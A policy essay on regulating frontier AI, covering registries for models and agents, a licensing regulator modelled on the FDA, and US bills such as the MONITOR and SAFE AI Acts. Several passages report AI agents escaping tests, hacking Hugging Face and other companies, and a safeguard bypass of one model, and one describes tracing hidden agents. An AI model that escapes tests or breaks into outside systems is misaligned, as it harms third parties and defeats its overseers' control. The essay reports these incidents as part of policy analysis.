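# Designing a Regulator for Frontier AI: Public Agencies, Private Regulators, Courts and Legal Infrastructure

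## What a frontier AI regulator would do and what legal infrastructure means

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Laws decide which models and developers count as frontier by the computing power used in training, the developer's revenue or spending, or what the model can do. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing, uses capability alone and sets no fixed threshold because the frontier keeps moving. Governments worry that people will use these models to attack computer systems or build biological weapons, and that the models may come to act in ways nobody can control. Frontier AI regulation is the rules and bodies a state uses to try to limit those dangers.

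Much of the difficulty in regulating frontier AI models comes from their being general-purpose. In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) compare such a model to a Swiss army knife, whose maker cannot list every use in advance. They imagine a restaurant that uses a model to take orders and later lets the same model answer customers' questions about allergens, where a mistake could kill someone.

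### The tasks of a regulator

A regulator first has to find out which models exist, who trained them and what their developers already know about their dangers. Somebody then has to set standards by deciding how much risk is acceptable and what companies must do about it. Testing shows what a particular model can do, often through "red-teaming", in which testers act as attackers. A regulator may also have the power to decide whether a model can go on the market or must come off it. It may investigate accidents and punish companies with fines, orders or the loss of a licence.

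Few bodies hold all of these powers. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates models and drafts voluntary guidance. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which proposes an early-warning system with a leading role for CAISI, acknowledges that CAISI has no mandate to collect compulsory reports of AI incidents or to enforce reporting. The UK AI Security Institute, a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, also tests frontier models, using access that developers grant by agreement. In the European Union, the company must investigate a serious incident. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the EU AI Act expressly requires the authorities to respond, for instance with a recall, only when the incident involves an AI system the Act classes as high-risk. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act leaves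 intervention to the European Commission's discretion.

The tasks depend on one another. A regulator needs both good tests and the power to block a model, because developers can ignore test results that it can't enforce, and officials without good tests would have to guess which models to block. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), a scheme for scoring countries' AI policies, gives its top mark for institutional authority to a body with guaranteed independence that can write rules, investigate widely and enforce directly.

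Private arrangements can do part of a regulator's job. For example, insurers and cloud providers could require laboratories to accept supervision in exchange for cover or computing power. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes such supervision by contract, but notes that a laboratory facing a halt to years of work can withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad. On this view, lasting oversight needs licensing, compulsory reporting and sanctions set out in statute.

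### Ways to regulate

A prescriptive rule tells a company exactly what to do. For example, a building code may require a smoke alarm on every floor, which an inspector can check by looking. The AI equivalent would specify which model designs or training methods a developer may use. Coglianese and Crum think this is infeasible because designs vary and change quickly, small differences in data or hardware can alter the result, and developers are often surprised by what a finished model can do.

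Under performance-based regulation, government sets the outcome and lets others decide how to achieve it. For example, a limit on a car's exhaust fumes lets the manufacturer choose any engine that stays under it. For a frontier model, the outcome might be that it gives a would-be bioweapon maker no more help than existing tools do. This approach works only if officials can name the harm in advance and measure whether a company has kept below the limit.

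Management-based regulation requires each company to write its own risk-management plan and then holds the company to it. American meat and poultry plants have worked under such a regime since the Department of Agriculture issued its rules in 1996. As Coglianese and Lazer describe in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), a plant must:

- chart its production process and identify what could contaminate the food at each stage;
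- find the points at which it can control each hazard, and set a limit for each point;
- monitor those limits, correct any breach and keep records.

The department's inspectors may read the plan and the records and take their own samples, but the department does not approve the plan beforehand. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that the method can work well where companies differ greatly and government has trouble measuring the outcome. Both conditions hold for frontier AI, so Coglianese and Crum recommend the method there. Its weakness is that "good management" is ambiguous, so a company can write an undemanding plan and follow it exactly. Frontier developers already publish plans of this kind, usually called safety frameworks, for limiting catastrophic risks from their models.

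Approval regulation bars a company from releasing a product until a public authority permits it, as with new medicines. Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024) defines it as a regime that requires a minimum of experiments and makes a government licence depend at least partly on them. The AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* quotes Markus Anderljung and colleagues as saying that similar permissions are common in air travel, power generation and banking.

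Liability works through the courts after someone is harmed. A diner who falls ill can sue the restaurant, and the prospect of paying damages gives every restaurant a reason to keep its kitchen clean. No official has to foresee each mistake. But the diner must show who caused the illness. With AI, the fault might lie with the developer, the supplier of the training data, the company that adapted the model or the person who used it. Coglianese and Crum warn that uncertainty about how courts will rule can weaken the deterrent.

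Approval controls a technology before it causes harm, while liability applies afterwards. The other approaches mostly impose duties before harm and penalties for breach. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that acting early creates stronger incentives, because a drug company cannot sell anything without approval, whereas a rich technology company can treat fines as a line in its annual budget. Damages are also little use after a catastrophe that nobody can reverse or that no company could afford to pay for. However, control before harm is harder for the regulator, who must know what to look for and how much of it is too much. For a new drug, the established science of clinical trials provides most of the answer, but frontier AI has no equivalent yet.

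Any of these regimes can suffer from capture, in which an overseer serves the companies it oversees instead of the public. Capture can come from outright bribery, but more often it happens because an official hopes for a later job in the industry or depends on the company for the information needed to judge it. Private overseers can also be captured, because the companies they inspect are their customers.

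### Hadfield's distinction between rules and legal infrastructure

Choosing among these approaches mostly means deciding what the rules should require. Gillian Hadfield, a law and economics scholar at Johns Hopkins University, has argued for more than a decade that the prior question of what produces the rules and makes them work gets too little attention.

Hadfield set out the idea of legal infrastructure in *Legal Infrastructure and the New Economy* (2012), before frontier AI existed. She had asked the chief lawyers of innovative companies where the legal system failed them. They complained about cost, but more about being unable to find the kind of help they needed. After Google bought YouTube, it had to comply with the laws of over 100 countries and could find no adviser who had handled such a problem across countries before. Hadfield defined legal infrastructure as the "legal resources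 available to individuals, organizations, and regulators to help govern relationships". The term covered statutes and court decisions, as well as contract templates, court procedures and lawyers' accumulated know-how. She argued that this infrastructure had become outdated because legislatures, agencies and a closed legal profession produced nearly all of it, with little competition.

Her 2017 book, *Rules for a Flat World*, kept the broad definition. In a passage quoted in the law-blog post *Legal Infrastructure* (2017), the book counts even the quality and price of legal advice as part of the infrastructure, which is meant to provide "a reliable framework for interaction". The book's remedy was to open rulemaking to private competitors. The blog post objects that treating law as infrastructure does not require choosing between the state and the market to supply it, since other arrangements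 exist.

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, an essay for the journal PNAS, Hadfield (2026) applies the idea to AI and defines legal infrastructure more narrowly, as the rules, institutions and processes that produce substantive rules and put them into effect. A speed limit, for example, is a substantive rule, and enforcing it requires infrastructure such as number plates, driving licences, traffic police and courts. Similarly, to enforce a ban on releasing models that help people make biological weapons, the state would have to know which models exist, somebody would need a credible way to test them, and a court would need jurisdiction over the company releasing them. Hadfield proposes registries for frontier models and for AI agents (systems that plan and act on their own), along with a market of licensed private regulators.

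The distinction is useful, but somebody must still decide how much risk the public should bear. That decision is substantive, and Hadfield's own scheme for private regulators leaves it to government.

### The pacing problem and the knowledge problem

Hadfield starts from two difficulties. The older one, the pacing problem, is that government moves more slowly than industry when technology changes fast. The European Commission modeled the AI Act it proposed in 2021 on product-safety law and built it around particular uses of AI. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, legislators had to add provisions for general-purpose models in the last stages of drafting.

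She regards the knowledge problem as new. Private companies that build frontier models hold most of the knowledge about how the models work, what they can do and how they might fail. Hiring better engineers into the civil service would only partly help, because some of the missing knowledge is secret and some does not exist.

A car company also has trade secrets, but it sells the whole car, so a safety agency can buy one, drive it into a wall and measure what happens to the crash dummy. Physics and engineering are public sciences, so the agency can predict from a few crashes how other cars of the same model will behave. Patents disclose much of the rest, and university researchers can build and test their own designs.

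A frontier developer usually keeps its model on its own computers, and customers send it questions over the internet. An outside tester can learn something this way. In Hadfield's example of a chatbot that might encourage users to harm themselves, a tester can type in worrying messages and record the replies. But the tester cannot see how often real users send such messages, or which later training and filters shaped the answers. The company may also change the model the following week, or send the question to a different model than the one the tester meant to test.

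A university cannot build its own copy either. Hadfield puts the cost of training a frontier model at tens of millions of dollars, with more to adapt and run it. Outsiders also lack the records of how millions of people use the finished product. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download and examine the model. But Hadfield says these developers often keep the data and methods to themselves, and some hold back their most advanced models.

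Even full access would leave gaps in a regulator's understanding, because no theory predicts how these models behave. Hadfield cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model further on examples of insecure computer code. The model learned to write insecure code, as they expected, but it also began advising people unhappy with their spouses to hire a hitman.

These are different kinds of obstacles, which matters for the design of a regulator. Secrecy is partly a legal problem, and a statute could require developers to admit inspectors, but legislation cannot supply the missing science.

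### Who holds which powers

Some governments have begun to act on these problems, but unevenly. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries using public information up to 31 August 2026. It found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

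A government can also do more than its formal powers suggest. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes vetting models, reported in July that companies had withheld models and then released them again under an evaluation process created by a White House executive order. Cato complained that outsiders did not know what had made the models too dangerous or what later made them safe enough. Three serious frontier AI bills are before Congress, but none has become law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reported on 1 December that Representative Lori Trahan was still reworking the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925).

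| Government | Powers over frontier models on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States, federal | CAISI tests models and drafts voluntary guidance; an executive order provides for evaluations; Congress has passed no frontier AI statute. |
| United States, states | California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, on pain of fines; New York's statute takes effect on 1 January 2027. |
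| European Union | The Commission, through its AI Office, can demand information about the most capable models, restrict them and fine their developers. |
| United Kingdom | The AI Security Institute tests models by agreement and has no statutory power to demand access or block a release. |
| China | Companies must register algorithms and public chatbots with the authorities. |

There are seven main positions on whether and how to go beyond existing law. Advocates of registration would first give government a reliable record of which models and agents exist. Supporters of a public regulator want an agency that can keep a dangerous model off the market. Others would hold developers to their own safety plans and to shared technical standards. A fourth proposal is an industry body that would write and enforce binding rules for its members under a public agency's supervision. Hadfield and Jack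 Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would have government license competing private regulators and require every developer to hire one. Supporters of liability would rely on courts to make developers pay for the harm they cause and expect insurers to police the risk. The seventh position is that existing law is enough when combined with voluntary commitments such as the White House Accord of September 2026.

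## The case for registering models and agents first

Advocates of registration argue that a state cannot regulate what it cannot see, so it should register frontier models before deciding what their makers must do. Hadfield calls this visibility "legibility", a term from the scholar James Scott. Early states could not tax land reliably until officials had maps showing each plot and who owed tax on it. Officials also needed people to have fixed names, so the Qin dynasty in China imposed legal surnames from the fourth century BCE.

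Modern regulators depend on similar records. In the United States, for example, a company must register a pesticide with the Environmental Protection Agency. A company that trains a frontier model has to register as a business, but that registration gives the government no information about the model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report that they were training a model above a set size and to share the results of certain safety tests. The Trump administration repealed the order in January 2025.

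Supporters of registration want it to come before substantive rules because experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared computer science's highest prize for the work behind today's models. Bengio and Hinton think AI threatens humanity's existence, while LeCun finds the idea ridiculous. Officials have little evidence of their own for judging who is right. A registry would give them some, and they could set it up before settling that question.

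### What developers would file

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, made the original proposal. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is a former justice of the California Supreme Court, Tim O'Reilly is a technology publisher, and Hadfield was then also an independent policy adviser to OpenAI. *AI Model Registries* (2024), a later report that Hadfield co-wrote, describes the registry as a centralized national database of frontier models. In Hadfield's 2026 restatement, a developer that wants to deploy such a model in the country would have to disclose:

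- the computing power and quantity of data it used in training, and the model's number of parameters, or weights;
- the nature and sources of the training data;
- the tests it has run on the model's behaviour and safety;
- what it knows about the model's capabilities and risks.

The developer would keep the model and the training files. It would not have to pass any test, but it would face penalties for an incomplete or fraudulent filing.

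The three proposed a threshold slightly above GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model in 2023. Hadfield explains that they chose it because government lacked knowledge about models beyond that point. They did not claim that models become dangerous there. A model above the threshold might be harmless, and registering it would help officials find out. They expected government to move the threshold as the technology advanced.

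Only the government would see the filings, as with tax returns. The draft EU AI Act of the time would instead have put details of each model in a public database. Hadfield and colleagues preferred confidentiality because developers have legitimate trade secrets and because the registry exists to inform officials. A separate law could require public disclosure. Officials would also see every developer's filing, while each company can only guess what its rivals have built. If one company reported a dangerous ability that the others had never tested for, officials could ask the others to test for it.

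The registry could start as a secure office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security. Hadfield hopes its staff would build the expertise for any later regulator.

### How a suspension would reach a bank

Commercial buyers would have to check that a model is registered before using it. Employers already have a similar duty to check that a new worker may legally work in the country. The 2023 proposal would have made it illegal for anyone, including private individuals, to use an unregistered model. Hadfield's restatement penalizes commercial buyers that fail to check. Buyers would do much of the monitoring, and a developer that refused to register would lose them as customers.

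The same check would let government stop the use of a model. Hadfield suggests that buyers might check a model's status each time they use it. Suppose a bank summarizes loan applications with a frontier model that runs on the developer's computers. Before sending each application to the developer, the bank's software would send the model's registration number to the registry, which would return either "valid" or "suspended".

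One morning another developer tells the registry that its new model can break into hospital networks. Officials fear that the bank's model can do the same, so they suspend its registration. A minute later the bank's software gets the reply "suspended" and sends the next application to a different registered model or to a loan officer. The bank would risk a penalty if it kept using the suspended model. Every other commercial customer is in the same position, so most business use of the model could end within minutes.

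A registry that can suspend models would need careful design. A bank that checked the registry only once a night would go on using a suspended model until the next check. If the registry's computers failed, the bank's software would need a rule for whether to keep using the model, and stopping could hurt customers if the bank relied on the model to catch card fraud. The registration number would have to identify one version of the model, because a developer can change what runs behind the same name. The developer could also still use a suspended model inside its own company.

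The United States government has already suspended an American company's model without having a registry. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export-control directive that in effect cut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. According to *Check Before Launch*, a case for mandatory vetting by the think tank Third Way, another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had taken no part in its earlier safety evaluations. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas 2026) reports that the government later lifted the restriction after informal negotiations. With a registry, the officials making the decision would already have had Anthropic's own account of Fable 5 and rival developers' accounts of their models.

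### Whether a registry would work

Cuéllar also co-wrote *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), a detailed critique of registration. It questions whether officials could reliably tell which models must register. Researchers have no agreed measure of catastrophic risk. Officials might decide that a model falls below a capability threshold, then discover that a new prompting technique or an added software tool pushes it above. Computing power is easier to measure, but researchers keep finding ways to give smaller models the abilities of larger ones, so a threshold based on computing power soon goes out of date.

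Hadfield replies that the threshold is meant to identify models that government knows little about, not dangerous ones, and that government can revise it. This addresses the complaint about measuring risk but is less convincing for smaller models. Officials would know nothing about a small model with surprising new abilities, yet a size threshold would exempt it from registration.

Officials would also have to check whether the filings are true. Guha and colleagues draw a comparison with the federal database in which sponsors of clinical trials must record their results. Sponsors had broken the reporting rules for almost 55 per cent of the trials in one sample, even though late reporting can cost them thousands of dollars a day. Officials had avoided punishing anyone. The buyers' check would not solve this, because a bank can see that a model is registered but cannot tell whether the developer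 described the training data honestly. Checking that would take inspectors with access to the company. However, there are far fewer frontier models than clinical trials, so a small staff could examine each filing closely.

Keeping the filings confidential also has drawbacks. Outside researchers could not check them for errors, and a single database describing how the leading models were made would attract spies. Hadfield and colleagues propose keeping the database highly secure, and a theft would do less damage because the weights and training files would stay with the developers.

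Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a summary of the same critique, warns that such regimes can be hardest on the companies with the least money. Hadfield thinks the burden would be modest, since a well-run developer should already have all the information the form requires.

A more basic difficulty is that a registry with the power to suspend models resembles a licensing authority. Guha and colleagues note that regulators often blur registration and licensing. Hadfield says that registration would impose no standards, yet she would let government suspend a model when it detects "significant enough risks". Somebody would have to decide how much risk is enough, which is the substantive decision that registration was supposed to postpone. Government could start collecting filings before making that decision, but it could not suspend models fairly until the decision was made.

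Finally, a developer could train a model and never sell it, so there would be no buyer to check anything. The security think tank CNAS (2023) proposed tracking the data centres capable of producing frontier models and requiring them to check the identity of customers who use large amounts of computing power. Government could then learn of a model while the developer was still training it, but this would require a much bigger system than a register of products.

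### Foreign and open-weight models

Koonin, in a paper for the Hoover Institution, objects that dozens of countries are pursuing frontier AI and that none of them can limit AI's capabilities alone. A registry has the narrower aim of setting conditions on the companies that sell or use a model at home, which a country can do even if it cannot stop a laboratory in Beijing from training that model.

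Thomas proposes a supervised industry body. If the developer of a foreign model keeps it on its own computers, he would bar cloud hosts, resellers and companies that build products on the model from offering it to Americans until the body had certified the version in use.

A developer that publishes its model's weights has little reason to cooperate, because it may have no American customers to lose. Thomas therefore puts the duty on the American company that deploys the model. The public agency supervising the industry body would keep a registry of cleared open-weight models. It would test each model once at public expense, so that companies wouldn't each have to pay for the same test. If a model failed, whoever had submitted it could propose a fix and pay for a second test. A company could deploy a registered model after attesting, under penalty, that it had not retrained the model to weaken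 its safeguards or make it more dangerous.

Thomas's registry goes further than Hadfield's because it requires a model to pass a test before being registered. It also relies on the deployer to be honest, since the deployer runs a private copy that the agency does not see. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads an open-weight model for internal use should have to check that it is registered. At the time, she considered open-weight models too small to count as frontier models.

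Thomas concedes that no blocking technique will stop a determined person from reaching a foreign model, but he argues that businesses account for most use and much of the risk. He may be right about accidents and careless deployment. But a person who wants help with a biological weapon can download a model at home, and neither kind of registry would prevent that.

### Giving AI agents a legal address

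Registering AI agents would help courts more than regulators. Hadfield cites a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in which an AI system must turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The agent might hire a warehouse, sign supply contracts and set prices while its user is away for days. Suppose it orders 10,000 kettles and never pays, and the supplier has only an email account that the agent opened. To sue, the supplier needs a defendant it can name, a court with authority over that defendant and an address where the legal papers can be delivered.

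Under company law, a company registers its name with the state, along with the address of someone authorized to receive legal papers, so a creditor doesn't have to track down the shareholders. Hadfield wants AI agents to have public, lasting identification that serves the same purpose.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan, Wei and colleagues, including Hadfield, describes how this could work. Somebody verifies the user's identity, as a bank does for a new customer, and then links it to the specific running copy of the agent. The agent gets a unique identifier, with cryptography to prevent forgery. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed that the identifier should also lead to the agent's developer and the company that deployed it.

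In the kettle case, the supplier's website would refuse the order until the agent presented a valid identifier. The supplier would not need the user's name at that point. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it if the supplier went to court, much as an internet provider can identify a customer in a criminal investigation. The supplier would then have someone to sue, though liability law would determine whether that person must pay.

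Hadfield argues that a public register would be needed even if online marketplaces ran their own identification schemes, because a private scheme binds only its members and an agent could harm someone outside it.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses of agent identifiers. Thieves could steal identifiers or the personal data behind them, and the loss of anonymity could deter whistleblowers. An identifier is also useless unless the people dealing with the agent recognize it. The identifier might carry certificates about the agent's safety, but certifiers can be careless. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often made no checks, and one researcher found that the sites it certified were less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

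Criminals have reason not to register their agents, but *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to trace an agent that has shown no identifier. Most capable agents run on a model that a company such as OpenAI hosts, and the company logs what each account sends to the model. An investigator plants a distinctive phrase, such as an odd reference number, where the agent will read it. The company then searches its logs from a narrow period for that phrase and finds the account. If a criminal uses software to reword what the agent reads, the investigator can instead plant a distinctive combination of topic, tone and layout that the agent needs for its task. In tests, the first method worked almost perfectly when operators were not hiding, and the second still worked when they were. Neither method can trace an agent whose model runs on its operator's own computer.

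The 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, shows why tracing matters. An OpenAI agent had escaped from a test, and the attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI. The companies made the connection only when their separate investigations converged. A commercial register would probably not have helped, since an agent breaking into a network does not have to show an identifier. Registration is useful for agents that do business openly, but tracing works better for agents that hide or act in ways their developers did not intend.

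Hadfield thinks there is a "reasonable chance" that the law will eventually treat some agents as legal persons, able to own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. Corporations acquired that status partly because tracing every deal back to individual members was expensive. Tracing agents' deals back to their users could become expensive too, and it may seem unfair to blame a user for something the agent did that nobody could have foreseen. But a supplier gains little by suing an agent with no money, so Hadfield says that such agents would need assets or insurance, and a public register would have to record which assets belong to which agent.

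### Registration in China and New York

China already makes companies register algorithms and chatbots. Its 2024 draft security standard for licensing AI models would also have required a model to answer a set share of questions from a standard list "correctly". China's example shows that a large state can make AI companies register. It also suggests that once companies need the state's permission, officials can attach demands about what a model may say. Hadfield's proposal does not contain such demands.

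New York has chosen a simpler register. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In September she announced that registration would begin in November, as Infobae reported in *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). The state has since opened an online portal, and developers have until 1 January 2027 to use it. Companies must register if they have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

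*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires a developer to file its name, its addresses, its main owners and three contacts, and to renew the filing at least every two years. The state will publish a list of the developers that have filed, but customers have no duty to check it. The filing covers none of the technical matters in Hadfield's registry, such as training data or known capabilities, although other parts of the Act require safety plans and incident reports.

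New York therefore registers companies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) likewise argues that laws should cover large developers rather than particular models. A list of companies needs less updating than a list of models. It also covers developers that never sell their models, because the duty to register applies to anyone who develops or operates a model in the state. But the state cannot use this list to tell customers that a particular model has become unsafe.

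New York's register is still untested. The office that will run it made its first full-time hire only in September, WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported. A spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that fail to register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Section 1428 forbids a large developer to operate a frontier model in New York without a current filing, but the penalty is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company it covers. The Act allows larger fines for other violations, but Section 1428 itself does not let the office take a model off the market.

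## The case for a public regulator that can block a model

Supporters of a public regulator want an official who can keep a dangerous model off the market, which New York's register doesn't provide. Their argument starts from harms that nobody can reverse or pay for, such as an epidemic that a model helped someone start. A company can't lose more than it owns, so it has too little reason to prevent damage beyond that amount. Lawsuits and fines are therefore least effective at deterring the worst harms, and supporters conclude that the state has to act before those harms happen.

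Supporters also argue that only the state may decide how much risk the public should bear. Suppose a new model would speed up vaccine research but has one chance in a thousand of helping to cause an epidemic. Reasonable people could disagree about whether to release it. Most of those who would fall ill are not the developer's customers and have no say in what it does, but they can vote for a government.

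Competition strengthens the argument, because a developer that spends three extra months on testing may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. An agency can make both wait. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, told a conference in October that there was "too much of a collective action problem" for the industry to police itself, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

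The United States government is also already blocking models, but no law sets out when it may do so. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the Trump administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria". MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the president's June executive order set up only a voluntary process and states that it does not authorize compulsory licensing. A statute could specify what a developer has to prove and let it appeal to a court.

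Licensing frontier models became a prominent idea in 2023 with *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a released model, and that the abilities then spread to other companies. They proposed safety standards, compulsory reporting to government and a way to enforce the standards, possibly through licences. OpenAI publicly supported licensing at the time, but American politics then turned against regulation, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts. Licensing returned to Congress in late 2026.

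### How drug approval works

The usual model for such an agency is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a company may sell a new drug in the United States. The company has to prove that the drug is safe and works, so the FDA can block a drug without proving that it is dangerous.

The company begins with laboratory and animal tests and sends the results to the FDA. Unless the FDA objects within 30 days, the company may start a first human trial, usually with 20 to 100 people, to find a safe dose. A second trial may involve several hundred patients. A third may involve up to about 3,000 and usually compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. At each stage, the company exposes more people only if the earlier results justify it. It then applies for FDA approval and cannot sell the drug without it.

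Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for more data, and each new submission restarted the 60 days. Thalidomide turned out to cause severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in other countries. In response, Congress in 1962 required the FDA's explicit approval before a new drug could be sold, and required companies to prove that their drugs worked.

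Because the FDA decides whether a product can be sold, it can influence every earlier step, including how a company designs its trials. The AI Now Institute argues that the regime also created knowledge, because a field of experts developed to run and judge the trials the law required.

### Which conditions hold for AI

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that government could simply copy this regime for AI. An AI product is harder to define than a drug. A tablet is the same in every pharmacy, but a developer can change a model every week and a customer can connect it to new tools. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require a new review after "substantial modifications", so someone would have to decide which changes are substantial. Responsibility is also harder to assign for a model than for a drug, which usually has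 one company behind it.

Carpenter and Ezell also point to deep uncertainty about the harm. After a trial with 3,000 patients, a statistician can estimate how often a drug damages the liver. Testers can measure a few of AI's dangers in a similar way, for instance by checking whether a model can break into a replica of a hospital's network. But according to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, they have no accepted way to measure a loss of human control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its own successors. For those dangers, an approval would rest mostly on officials' judgment.

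Tests of AI models can also harm people who took no part in them, whereas a drug trial puts at risk volunteers who have agreed to take part. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was being tested at the time. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests because someone had left the test environment connected to the internet (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Staged testing therefore protects outsiders less well with AI than with drugs. But the case for public control is stronger because these outsiders never agreed to the risk.

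AI regulation also differs from drug regulation because the FDA approves a drug for a particular illness. It will accept severe side effects from a cancer treatment that it would never accept from a headache pill. A general-purpose model has no single use against which a regulator can weigh its dangers. An AI regulator could set a limit on specific harms, but it would struggle to judge whether a model's benefits justified exceeding that limit.

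The comparison with the FDA holds best for the legal powers. Congress could put the burden of proof on developers. Khan counts only about five frontier laboratories in the United States, so an agency could follow each closely. The science is much weaker. Carpenter and Ezell think lawmakers should learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better tests. AI Now's history of the FDA suggests that waiting for the science could be a mistake, because the agency's power to refuse approval helped produce the science behind drug regulation. An approval regime for AI could begin with the dangers that testers can already measure.

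### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Two of the three serious frontier AI bills would come close to such a regime. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the bills on 4 December in Transformer, an AI policy newsletter. Schiff's MONITOR Act was new that week. The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act comes from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. According to Targeted News Service, they published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill, on 2 December.

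| | MONITOR Act, as described on 4 December 2026 | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft of 2 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| What requires a check first | Release | Release and use inside the company |
| Who can block | A new regulator in the Commerce Department, by withholding approval | The Secretary of Commerce |
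| Limits on growth in capabilities | No direct limits | CAISI may require them |

The MONITOR Act is closer to drug approval, because a developer could not release a model without permission. If officials did nothing, the model would stay off the market. Under the SAFE draft, a model would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary could stop one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. This appears to depend more on the Secretary's willingness to act, but the SAFE draft's evaluators would see a model earlier and would not rely on a private tester's report. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE draft the strongest of the three bills. The third, the FRONTIER Act, would set no binding federal safety standards.

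The SAFE draft is also the first bill to deal directly with the pace of development. CAISI could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources used to build them. For instance, a company might have to promise that its next model would use no more than three times the computing power of the last. A limit on computing power would be easier to enforce than one on capabilities, because there is no agreed way to measure how fast capabilities grow. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

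The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately after the bill became law, but most other measures would start 18 months later. The sponsors also want civil penalties and would let states pass stronger laws. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from Jacobs's office, Maloy said developers "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide release.

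### Emergency orders and charters

ARI's blueprint would let the government stop models without requiring developers to get permission for each release. It would cover developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Each developer would publish a safety framework that met federal minimum standards. Government examiners would continuously test its models and inspect its safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve keeps teams of supervisors at the largest banks. The regulator could tighten the standards but never let the margin of safety fall below the level it had already set.

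If a danger arose that the standards did not cover, a senior official could order the developer to stop training, using or releasing the model. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The order would then stay in force during a quick court review, but would lapse if the court took too long. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

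If examiners found on a Monday morning that a model could disable a power station's controls, an official could halt the model that day, and the government would have until Thursday morning to go to court. That deadline limits the damage from a mistaken order. But the court's standard works better for dangers that testers can demonstrate than for those they only suspect, and evidence of a loss of control may come too late. ARI partly addresses this by requiring each framework to specify in advance when the developer must stop. If the regulator and the developer disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, work would halt until they settled it.

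Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, would license the companies themselves. She released her framework for a National AI Charter Act on 1 October but has not introduced it as a bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes it as modelled on the licensing of national banks. Congress would have to approve the charter of any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would approve charters for smaller companies. Companies would have to seek approval again every ten years, and high-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities before release.

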